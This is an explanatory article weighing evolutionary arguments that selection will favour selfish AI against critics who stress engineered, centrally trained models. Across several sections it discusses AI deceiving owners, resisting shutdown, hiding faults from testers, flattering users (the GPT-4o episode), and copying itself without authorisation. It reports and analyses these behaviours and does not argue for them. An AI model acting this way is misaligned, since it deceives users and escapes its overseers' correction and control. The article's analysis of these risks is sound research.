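# Critiques of Evolutionary Analogies for Engineered and Centrally Trained AI

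## The argument that natural selection will shape AI, and what its critics deny

Natural selection changes a population when some of its members leave more descendants than others. The process does not depend on genes or cells, and some researchers expect it to act on artificial intelligence as well. They fear that the AI systems that spread most widely will be those that deceive people, resist shutdown and gather power. The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace it to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world".

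The current debate centres on a version of the argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argued that competition between companies and between states will produce selfish AI even if nobody sets out to build it. Critics answer that AI is not much like a wild population, because engineers design it, a few companies train it, customers pick the versions they like, computers copy it exactly, and no model reproduces unless someone agrees to run it. Boudry and Friederich, two of the critics, accept that some kind of selection occurs but dispute what it will favour for as long as people do the selecting.

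### Lewontin's conditions

Both sides start from the same definition. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, a formulation that the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, put them, they are:

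1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations.

While these conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so offspring may resemble their parents through genes or culture. He also didn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

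One of Lewontin's examples bears directly on AI. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a tube with an enzyme that copies them. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Although the experimenters had set these conditions themselves, Lewontin counted the outcome as natural selection.

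Natural selection in this minimal sense therefore includes both artificial selection, in which people decide what reproduces, whether deliberately or without a plan, and blind selection, in which no agent with foresight decides, though people ordinarily distinguish the two. Because the definition is so broad, it is easy to satisfy, but no one can predict from its three conditions alone which traits will spread.

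### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks takes over the three conditions and renames heredity "retention". The fitness of an AI system, on this approach, is how much others run it, copy it or build on it. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems vary, spread at different rates and resemble their predecessors, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition makes natural selection a dominant force in AI development, strong enough to blunt developers' safety measures.
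3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports premise 1 by arguing that AI systems will vary because armies, firms and private users will adapt them to different purposes. Retention requires only some similarity between one version and the next, which developers secure by modifying an old model, training a new one to imitate it, or reusing its design and data. Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more than others. An appendix adds a stricter formulation, taken from Godfrey-Smith: a particular trait must vary, covary with how much information individuals leave behind, and partly cause that difference. It is much harder to show that a trait such as deceptiveness meets these conditions than to show that AI systems vary and spread unequally.

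Hendrycks supports premise 2 with a scenario and some history. In the scenario, one company tells its AI agent (a system that pursues goals with little supervision) never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and generally does better, so it spreads. The history runs from Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules that people could inspect, to present systems, which learn from data in ways their makers only partly understand. It shows that developers have given up transparency for performance, but not that they choose selfish systems. Hendrycks relies on premise 3 for that step.

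Selfishness here means behaviour that spreads or preserves a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Hendrycks's example is the male lion that kills cubs fathered by rivals and so leaves more of its own. Altruism also evolves, but mainly when the beneficiary is a relative or can return the favour. He argues that neither condition will protect people, because advanced AI will have little information in common with humans and little to gain from trading with them.

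Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. An AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed often counts as selfish, and so does one that is kind to other AIs but not to people. He notes that selfishness need not involve seeking power, since an agent can sometimes spread better by giving power up. On the weakest reading, his conclusion is that successful AI systems will often displace people, which few critics would deny. Critics dispute the stronger reading, that such systems will deceive their owners and seize control.

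Premise 2 is also hedged, since Hendrycks writes that natural selection "may be" a dominant force. He is sure that selection will occur but leaves open how intense it will be. He argues that it will be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones and if competition is fierce. A critic can therefore accept that selection is real and still argue that it is too weak to matter.

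### How a frontier model is made and released

The phrase "engineered and centrally trained" AI refers to an industrial process that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages. Developers first collect and filter data. In pre-training, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with further examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations attempt it.

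Developers alternate post-training with tests until a version meets their specifications. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. They choose a candidate for release from these checkpoints and from models trained with alternative recipes. They connect it to other software and deploy it, either keeping the weights on their own servers or publishing them for anyone to download. They later update the model and eventually replace it.

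A lineage is a chain of models, each derived from an earlier one, and these chains can join. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them back into one, so a single model could have several parents.

People thus intervene at every point that Lewontin's conditions mention, by creating the variants and deciding which ones to run and what passes to the next version. Hendrycks nevertheless declines to call this artificial selection and set it apart from what happens to lions, because he thinks the people nominally in charge have little freedom. A company that wants to survive picks the model that keeps it competitive, which may not be the safest one. If someone selects an AI for competitiveness, he writes, "this is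 easily interpreted as natural selection", and on that view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He adds that even well-meant selection can fail, because training objectives cannot weed out every form of deception and people may come to depend on a system before they discover its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that his prediction of selfishness depends on selection being blind, and that selection can meet the minimal definition without being blind.

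One episode gives some support to each side. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April 2025, and the model turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger.

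This is roughly what Hendrycks describes. The company gave more weight to signs of user approval than to its testers' misgivings, and it spread a trait that its own published guidelines discourage. But three days after the rollout OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, and it then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Animal populations have no comparable way to reverse the spread of a trait. How far the episode supports Hendrycks depends on whether companies will remain able and willing to reverse such choices when doing so loses them customers.

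### The Price equation

The two influences in that story, selection among versions and deliberate correction of a version, have separate places in an equation that George Price published in 1970. Hendrycks cites it as proof that Darwinian reasoning needs no biology. It reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is mean fitness times the change in the mean trait. The covariance term, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. In the last term, Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its descendants, and E averages these differences over the population after weighting each by fitness.

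*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation in a few lines. Let q be a type's share of the population, and q′ the share of the next population that descends from it, so that q′ = qw/w̄, where w is the type's fitness and w̄ is mean fitness. The mean trait changes by Σq′z′ − Σqz, where z is a type's trait value and z′ is the average among its descendants. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z). Only the shares change in the first sum, and only the trait values change in the second. Multiplying both sums by mean fitness gives Price's two terms. Frank identifies the first term with selection and the second with everything else.

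Suppose that half of all deployed models score 0 on a scale of flattery and half score 1, and that users prefer flattery, so the first type has fitness 1 and the second 1.5. Mean fitness is 1.25. Fitness times flattery score averages 0.75, and the product of the two averages is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the covariance is 0.125. Dividing this by mean fitness gives a rise of 0.1 in mean flattery. This matches the change in shares, as flatterers go from 50 to 60 per cent of the population and mean flattery from 0.5 to 0.6.

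If the developers now retrain every descendant to score 0.1 lower than its parent, the second term becomes −0.1 × 1.25 = −0.125, which cancels the first. Mean flattery stays at 0.5, although selection is as strong as before. But if fitnesses stay the same, selection pushes the mean up by about another 0.09 in the next round, and the developers have to retrain again.

The cancellation is more often partial. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, imagines a shopper choosing the best of three apples, which have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The choice raises average quality by 0.4, but the shopper's rough handling lowers the quality of each apple by 0.05, so the net gain is 0.35.

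Human control of AI can act on both terms of the equation. Retraining a model acts on the second term, while deciding which model to run acts on the first because it helps determine fitness. If buyers and developers reliably reject models that flatter, the covariance between flattery and fitness is negative, and selection itself reduces flattery. The equation does not supply these values. It is an identity that holds for any population, whatever causes it to change, and Okasha and Otsuka show in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that reading its terms as causes takes further assumptions. Whether the equation explains anything is disputed.

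### A different analogy

Hendrycks's argument is easy to confuse with another evolutionary comparison that often appears beside it, which likens training a single network to the evolution of a brain. Evolution favoured humans who left offspring, yet humans came to want many other things, and a network rewarded for one objective might likewise end up with other goals. That worry concerns one set of weights during one training run, and it would arise even if the world contained only one AI. Hendrycks's argument concerns which AIs spread in a population. In lecture slides that share his paper's title, he compares the two views under the heading "Training Goes Awry vs Evolution". On the evolutionary view, some misalignment is inevitable because training objectives are not the only thing shaping AI. Showing that training a network is unlike evolving a brain therefore does not answer his argument.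 Neither do objections to instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because that claim does not depend on selection.

### Where the objections fall

Critics attack different premises, and some grant most of the argument before they part from it.

| Objection | Premise attacked | What the critic denies |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are at best a marginal Darwinian population | 1 | That meeting the minimal conditions is enough for selection to build complex adaptations |
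| A few companies steer a few lineages | 1 and 2 | That AI systems vary enough for selection to be strong |
| Designers foresee what their changes will do | 2 | That selection, more than design, accounts for the traits AI systems have |
| People breed AI much as they breed dogs | 3 | That selection favours selfishness when people do the selecting |
| Buyers and regulators reward traits that serve people | 2 and 3 | That competition works against safety |
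| Computers copy models exactly | 1 | That goals vary from copy to copy and drift over time |
| People control computing power and deployment | 2 | That AI systems can reproduce against human wishes |
| Foresighted agents could agree to end selection | 2 | That competition has to continue |
| Darwinian language only redescribes events | 1 | That meeting the conditions explains or predicts anything |

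Several of these objections rest on facts about who makes decisions today, and those facts can change. Hendrycks says that his concern is mainly with future AI. A fair test therefore has to ask how each objection fares as people hand over more of the work, and four stages of autonomy serve for that:

1. People design and release models. AI may help with the work, but people choose the training recipe, the candidate and the moment of release.
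2. AI designs its successors while people allocate computing power. People no longer originate most of the variants, but they still decide which ones run, and on how many chips.
3. AI also allocates resources. AI systems decide which models receive chips, money and customers, under whatever general supervision people retain.
4. AI copies itself unsupervised. Models obtain computing power and run new copies without anyone's permission.

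The boundaries between stages are not sharp. According to OpenAI's account, existing models already write some of the ideal responses used in post-training, which is a small part of designing a successor. Different companies may also be at different stages at the same time.

Boudry and Friederich describe the far end of this scale in terms from animal breeding. A domesticated population is one whose reproduction people control, though it need not be safe or tame. A feral population was once domesticated and now reproduces without human control, as AI would at stage 4. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing for resources could gravely endanger human societies. But they do not accept that selection must be blind once human control ends, because an AI with enough foresight might plan its own evolution, choosing which features to develop or discard.

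## What makes a population Darwinian, and whether AI systems form one

Wolves and Spiegelman's RNA molecules both meet Lewontin's three conditions, but the ancestors of wolves evolved eyes and lungs, while the RNA evolved little beyond faster copying. Because the conditions alone do not explain this difference, Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a set of scales. A population that scores high on them is a paradigm case, in which selection can build complicated new structures. A marginal population scores low or lacks some of the features the scales measure. Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is far from the paradigm, so what holds for wild animals may not hold for AI.

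### Five scales

The scales that Godfrey-Smith proposes are:

- **Fidelity of heredity (H):** how closely offspring resemble their parents. If a variant leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals but fewer than half of them inherit its advantage, it loses ground anyway. Biologists call the general breakdown of selection through bad copying "error catastrophe".
- **Abundance of variation (V):** how much individuals differ and how readily new differences arise.
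- **Competition for reproduction (α):** how far one individual's success reduces another's.
- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C, for continuity):** whether small changes in an individual make only small changes to its fitness.
- **Dependence on intrinsic character (S):** how far differences in reproduction come from individuals' own features and not from circumstances. Long legs are intrinsic to an animal, and a lightning strike is not.

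Lewontin did not require competition for natural selection, and gave the example of bacteria growing in plentiful broth. But *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) develops Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations capable of paradigmatic selection. The difference matters for AI because, in a fast-growing market, a better product can gain users faster than a mediocre one without forcing it out, and both can keep growing.

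Godfrey-Smith calls his list "obviously incomplete" and does not expect anyone to measure these properties precisely. He suggests scoring them as high, intermediate or low, or just high or low. In a book review, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, O'Connor (2012) doubts that coarse scores solve the problem. She imagines one population whose fitness landscape is moderately smooth throughout, and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. Both might receive the same average smoothness score but would evolve quite differently.

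### How a trait spreads and how it began

The scales matter most when natural selection is used to explain how a trait came to exist. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes such origin explanations from distribution explanations, which are about why an existing trait became common or rare. Although selection cannot favour a variant that has not yet appeared, he argues that it makes some new variants much more likely to appear by multiplying the individuals that are one step short of them.

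Suppose a useful trait requires mutation A and then mutation B, and B occurs in one birth in a million. If only one individual in a population of a million carries A, the combination will take roughly a million generations to appear. If A is useful on its own and selection spreads it to everyone, about one newborn per generation will have both. Repeated over many steps, this process can produce an eye. It works only if offspring reliably inherit A, if A brings some benefit before B arrives, and if carriers of A do better because of A and not by luck. These conditions correspond roughly to high H, high C and high S, respectively.

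A trait that already exists can spread under much weaker conditions. In the earlier Price equation example, flattering models rose from 50 to 60 per cent of the population in one round, without any new mutation or a fitness landscape to climb.

### What reproduces

Scoring AI on these scales requires first deciding what counts as an individual. Godfrey-Smith starts from the idea that reproduction is the making of a new individual, caused mainly by particular earlier individuals of the same kind. He then collects cases that are hard to fit to this definition. A grove of quaking aspen looks like hundreds of trees but grows from a single root system, so a new trunk could count as either an offspring or further growth of the same individual. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions that descend asexually from one fertilised egg are parts of one scattered individual.

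A population can evolve even if parents don't do the copying or supply any material to their offspring. HIV clearly evolves, yet it causes an infected cell to make the new virus particles, which contain nothing of the old particle except by accident. So the fact that engineers and servers copy AI systems doesn't rule out AI evolution. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a similar process in neuroevolution, a technique for breeding neural networks, where an outside algorithm copies each network and adds mutations by rules the programmer sets. The networks still vary and leave unequal numbers of descendants.

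For individuals made of smaller reproducing parts, as animals are made of cells, Godfrey-Smith adds three measures of reproduction:

- **Bottleneck (B):** how far each generation narrows to a small beginning, such as one cell. A mutation at that point reaches the whole of the new body.
- **Germ line (G):** how far only specialised parts can found the next generation. Egg cells can, and skin cells can't.
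- **Integration (I):** how far the parts depend on one another and work as a whole.

When the whole scores higher on these measures, selection among its parts weakens. A liver cell, however vigorous, leaves no descendants in the next generation of organisms because of its position in the body. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of Darwinian character "de-Darwinizing".

At least five things in AI could count as the reproducing unit. The most obvious is a set of weights, which computers copy millions of times to serve users. Those copies are identical, so selection cannot act among them, whether they count as separate offspring or as parts of one individual. Selection requires weights that differ, such as those of an original model and a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further for a particular use. Weights do have something like a bottleneck, since all running copies of a model come from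 one saved file. They also have an imperfect germ line. Anything a running copy learns in a conversation is normally lost when the conversation ends, but a company can train later models on records of conversations and on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Developers can reuse a training recipe (the architecture, data and procedures behind a model) in a successor, even when they start again with fresh weights. Recipes also spread between companies through publications and shared code. An agent template consists of the instructions, tools and stored memories that turn a general model into an agent. People can copy and alter it separately from the weights it runs on. Similarly, the fungus in a lichen forms its own spores, which must meet suitable algae before they can make a new lichen.

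A product line, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, is a more doubtful case. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes current large language models as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain a system and keep the improvements, much as if an animal could pass on what it had learned, but the system does not multiply. On that view, a product line grows like a single organism. The last candidate is companies, which vary and compete but, as Rainey points out, do not ordinarily produce offspring companies that resemble them.

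There may be no single right choice of what to count as a member of the population, but anyone making an evolutionary argument has to keep to one choice throughout. Someone who combines the exact copying of weights, the abundant variation of prompts and the fierce competition between companies has not described any actual population.

### Drexler's claim about what selection acts on

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that most talk of AI evolution misidentifies the unit of selection. In *The Resource Frame* (2026) he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Animals that die before reproducing leave no descendants, so the intelligence of surviving lineages evolved to help animals stay alive. Training, by contrast, adjusts parameters to reduce errors on a task. The objective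 does not include the system's continued existence, and even a bad intermediate version contributes, because the next adjustment starts from it. Drexler concludes that survival drives do not arise by default, though he allows that they could in particular cases, for instance from reinforcement learning or from imitating people in the training data.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, uses this point against biologists who warn that AI may evolve. On his account, a gene has "interests" because its future numbers depend on what it does. A deployed language model that seems to deceive someone has no such interests, because its spread does not depend on whether the deception works.

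Drexler's claim is right as a description of a training run. Training repeatedly alters one network, and there are no rival networks whose numbers rise or fall. In the Price equation, all the change belongs to the transmission term. But after training, developers compare finished checkpoints and release one, customers choose among products, and companies withdraw the failures. Drexler also writes that systems get deployed "based on how well they serve human purposes", so his claim is better read as being about the criterion of selection, which he takes to be usefulness and not survival.

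That contrast is less sharp than it looks, because survival in the wild is also a result, not a criterion that anything applies. Faster cheetahs catch more gazelles and leave more cubs, so speed spreads. Similarly, any trait that keeps a model in service will tend to persist, although no training objective includes persistence. Drexler's optimism about survival drives is justified if models stay in service only because they are useful. But if they also stay because they are hard to replace or hide faults from testers, selection will favour those traits too.

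Boudry's version is too strong for the same reason. Developers release and copy a model whose false answers get it through an evaluation, but may retrain one that fails, so a model's spread can depend on whether a deception works. Boudry has a better argument in his paper with Friederich. They write that selection would build up deceptiveness only if each generation of models were slightly more selfish than the last without provoking an effective response from designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The GPT-4o update was one such step, and OpenAI reversed it within days.

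Drexler also observes that many AI products now assemble dozens of models for a task and then disband them, which leaves no lasting entity to have drives. But evolution doesn't require a lasting assembly. The amoebae that form slime moulds live separately while food is plentiful and join into a crawling slug when it runs short, and they still evolve. Similarly, if a company keeps and copies the configuration that assembles the models, that configuration can form a lineage even though each assembly is brief.

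### Tierra and four AI populations

Software can come much closer to the paradigm than any commercial AI does. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory filled with small programs that copied themselves. Ray wrote only the first of these, which was 80 instructions long. The rest arose through copying errors and random changes. When memory ran short, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly starting with the oldest. Parasites 45 instructions long soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Later programs resisted the parasites, and some exploited them in turn.

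Tierra scores high for heredity and variation because programs were copied well but imperfectly, and for competition because memory was finite. A program's success also depended largely on its own code, though parasites needed hosts nearby. Ray had to design for smoothness, because a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks the program. He devised a small instruction set in which altered programs often still ran. But innovation in Tierra eventually declined, which suggests that high scores on the five scales aren't enough for open-ended evolution.

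No one has measured these properties for AI. The following scores are judgments from how the systems work, on Godfrey-Smith's coarse scale.

| Dimension | Frontier model generations | Fine-tuned open-weight models | Agents with inherited prompts and memories | Self-copying malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity (H) | Intermediate: recipes carry over, but weights may start afresh | High: a fine-tune keeps most of what its parent learned | Intermediate: text copies exactly, but agents rewrite it and the underlying model changes | High: copies are normally identical |
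| Variation (V) | Low: each model is expensive, so there are few | High: many people can afford to make one | High: changing a prompt costs almost nothing | Low: most malware has no source of new variants |
| Competition (α) | Intermediate: models compete for chips and customers, but the market is growing | Low to intermediate: downloading one model does not remove another | Varies: high if agents share a fixed budget | Low to intermediate: several strains can infect one machine |
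| Smoothness (C) | Uncertain: developers often make large changes at once | Intermediate to high: a little extra training usually changes behaviour a little | Intermediate: some changes of wording do nothing and others break the agent | Low: a random change usually breaks the program |
| Intrinsic character (S) | Intermediate: quality matters, and so do the company's wealth and customer base | Intermediate: quality matters, and so does the publisher's reputation | Intermediate: much depends on the model underneath | Intermediate to high: success depends on the code and on which machines are vulnerable |
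| Reproduction | Doubtful: replacement looks like growth | Clear: parent and offspring exist side by side | Clear if agents found new agents, otherwise closer to learning | Clear: each infection creates a new copy |

The frontier models that dominate public discussion score as the least Darwinian of the four. Fine-tuned models and agents score higher, although each has weak points. O'Connor's objection has some force here, because a model generation may reliably inherit its predecessor's skill at arithmetic but hardly any of its manner. Hendrycks's argument depends on the heredity of deceptiveness in particular, which an overall heredity score (H) would not reveal.

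Boudry and Friederich propose a further dimension, the balance between vertical inheritance from a few parents and horizontal transfer between lineages. AI developers borrow freely from one another, and they argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix in this way. That is probably true of some kinds of selection, since a company that copies a rival's best idea no longer falls behind for lack of it, but it can't be true in general. Bacteria exchange genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, and this exchange has helped bacteria evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another.

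Agents with inherited memories deserve the closest watch because the properties they lack are easy to add. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask of any agent system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five things: creation of new instances without human help; prompts, memories or other components that persist and are passed on; ways to vary those components, such as rewriting or merging; selection pressures, including benchmarks and market performance; and access to outside resources such as cloud computing. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. By Godfrey-Smith's criteria, this is one individual learning. It would become reproduction if the agent, or its owner, started new agents from the revised material and kept the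 ones that did best.

These checks can show that an evolutionary loop exists, but not how much it can produce. For instance, they don't cover how smooth the fitness landscape is, and Ray had to work to make Tierra's smooth enough.

### Why marginal does not mean harmless

Evolution could give cause for concern even if AI systems form only a marginal Darwinian population, as several cases show. Prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way, cause mad cow disease, though Godfrey-Smith finds it "very dubious" that they reproduce at all. Grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain without anything new having to evolve, a process that Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, calls largely ecological. Most computer viruses do plenty of damage, although they are marginal on Boudry and Friederich's own account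 because they don't mutate.

A low score does support the narrower claim that selection by itself is unlikely to originate complex traits in the population. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects evolution to turn harmless AI systems into cunning, power-seeking ones. But Hendrycks's argument may not need evolution to originate these traits. Drexler points out that language models learn from enormous amounts of writing by people who want to go on living and who pursue power and resources, and that models can reproduce these patterns when something in the context activates them. If training already supplies deceptive or power-seeking variants, selection only has to make them more common, and a marginal population is enough for that.

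This weakens the critics' case less than it may seem. If a trait comes from training rather than from a long series of selected steps, developers may be able to remove it by further training, before or after it spreads. The dispute then depends on whether developers can detect such traits and whether they have reason to remove them, and Godfrey-Smith's scales don't measure either.

Populations can also move along the scales. The cells of an animal's body are ordinarily de-Darwinized, but mutations can release a cell from the controls on its division, and its descendants then compete as a tumour. The tumour usually dies with its host, but Rainey notes that a few tumours have become transmissible. The cancers that spread among dogs and among Tasmanian devils began as parts of an animal and became Darwinian populations, with lineages that have accumulated mutations and undergone selection over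 many generations. People can move AI up the scales without such a dramatic change.

### Darwinian properties imposed from outside

Rainey's 2023 paper explains how an environment can make a population Darwinian when its members aren't Darwinian on their own. In his hypothetical pond, a single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat attached to the reed at the water's surface. Each mat eventually becomes too heavy and collapses, and a cell from a surviving mat drifts to the empty reed and founds another. The cells have no machinery for making mats reproduce, but the spacing of the reeds and the single founding cell cause the mats to vary, leave offspring and resemble their parents. Over time, selection favours cells that make long-lived mats, even if those cells divide more slowly. Rainey calls such an environment an ecological scaffold.

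His group also imposed a scaffold in the laboratory. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which look yellow together. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. Green cells grow faster, and when the researchers chose communities at random, green had taken over after 35 rounds. When they selected for yellow, the communities stayed mixed because selection among communities overcame selection among cells.

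Rainey applies this to people and the AI on their devices. The devices do not reproduce, but suppose a society required everyone to carry one and copied the contents of parents' devices to their children's. The pairs of person and device would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make the partners increasingly dependent on each other, until the rule was no longer needed.

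The logic is sound, but the example fits existing AI poorly. Companies replace their models within a year or two, while a human generation lasts decades, so little of what a parent's device had learned might survive long enough for a child to inherit. Tying selection to human births would also allow very few rounds of it. Rainey's later paper describes a faster route. If companies encode their routines, knowledge and decision procedures in portable AI systems, someone could copy those systems into new settings and recruit staff around them. The resulting firms would resemble their parent firms, which companies ordinarily do not, and market competition could select the combinations of business and AI that left the most descendants. Rainey expects such firms to retain people partly for their willingness to follow the AI's routines.

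A scaffold can exist outside biology, and its effects can be unintended. An online marketplace would do for agents roughly what the wells did for bacteria if every week it copied the agent templates that had earned the most, let their owners alter them slightly, and deleted the rest. Each template would be a distinct unit with a clear parent, and because places were limited, one template's gain would be another's loss. The operator would still control reproduction, as Rainey's group did, and could change the criterion. But while the criterion was earnings, any trait that raised them would spread, including traits the operator had never thought about.

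### The scores at each stage of autonomy

At stage 1, where people design and release models, frontier generations are marginal mostly for economic reasons. Models are few and expensive, and much of their success depends on who owns them. Developers can also deliberately keep the scores low. Drexler describes "fleet learning", in which all copies of a system share updates based on their pooled experience. A copy that performs well then gains no descendants of its own, which de-Darwinizes the copies much as a germ line de-Darwinizes the cells of a body.

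Variation is the first score to rise at stage 2. AI that designs its successors can propose many more candidates than human engineers, though these will be directed guesses rather than random mutations. People still allocate computing power, so success depends on the traits they notice and reward. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this kind of arrangement a "breeder" scenario and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

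Competition probably increases at stage 3, because AI systems dividing a limited stock of chips can give more to one lineage only by giving less to another. The score for intrinsic character rises if the AI systems in charge favour the models that perform best, and falls if they favour their own relatives or trading partners, since a model's fate then depends more on its connections than on its qualities. A lower score would move the population away from the Darwinian paradigm without making it any safer for people.

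At stage 4, a population of AI systems could come to resemble Tierra, with accurate copying, competition for machines, and success that depends on a system's own ability to find and hold them. Müller and colleagues report in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but warn that it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Whether it does depends largely on variation. An agent that copied itself exactly and never changed could spread but not adapt, like most computer viruses. An agent that rewrote its instructions and passed the changes on to its copies would have the heritable variation that those viruses lack.

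## Whether a few steered model lineages leave room for selection

Most people who use AI use a model from one of a few companies, and those companies decide what goes into each new version. This is the basis of an objection about numbers:

1. Selection shapes a population only if many reproducers compete over many generations.
2. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and each has produced few generations of models.
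3. So developers' choices, together with accidents, account for what these models are like, and selection adds little.

Premise 1 holds for the origin of complex traits but not for the spread of existing ones, which can happen among three competitors within a year. Figures from 2026 largely support Premise 2.

### Counting the lineages

Five developers led in computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, followed by Google DeepMind with about 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta with 1.00 million and SpaceXAI with 0.62 million. All of these estimates have wide margins of error.

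A plain count of five gives SpaceXAI the same weight as OpenAI, whose share was nearly three times as large. Ecologists and economists allow for unequal sizes by calculating an effective number, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four lineages hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squared shares add up to 0.30 (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), so the effective number is about 3.3. Four equal lineages would give 4, while one lineage with 97 per cent and three with 1 per cent each would give 1.06. The sum of squares is also the probability that two users picked at random depend on the same lineage.

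Use is more concentrated than computing power. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) gives the analytics firm Sensor Tower's figures for shares of active users. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) covers visits to the websites of the seven largest chatbots, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers websites and apps combined for six chatbots.

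| What is counted | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of five developers, December 2025 (Epoch AI) | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | 4.5 |
| Active users, May 2026 (Localogy) | ChatGPT 46%, Gemini 28%, Claude 10% | about 3.2 |
| Website visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 57%, Gemini 25%, Claude 12% | about 2.5 |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | ChatGPT over 81% | about 1.5 |

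The choice of what to count thus makes a threefold difference, and the choice of population matters too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the same five developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend social media posts. Epoch AI also counts six leading Chinese firms, which would bring the number of developers to eleven, still a tiny population by biological standards.

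The generations are also few, though they come quickly. Epoch AI's list of releases shows four OpenAI versions between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or a new version about every seven weeks. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a desire for self-preservation has to be programmed in or else arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". At OpenAI's pace, a thousand generations would take about 140 years. Hendrycks agrees that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, but he expects AI systems that develop their own successors to fit several generations into a few minutes.

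### Why chance matters more among few competitors

Drift is random change in the make-up of a population. Suppose half of a population has a trait that brings 10 per cent more offspring. Selection alone would raise the trait's share from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation. In the standard model, drift typically moves a trait with share p away from its expected share by √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the size of the population. With 10,000 members, this is half a percentage point, so the effect of selection is easy to see. With four members, it is 25 points, about ten times the effect of selection. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift only if the proportional advantage is larger than 1/N.

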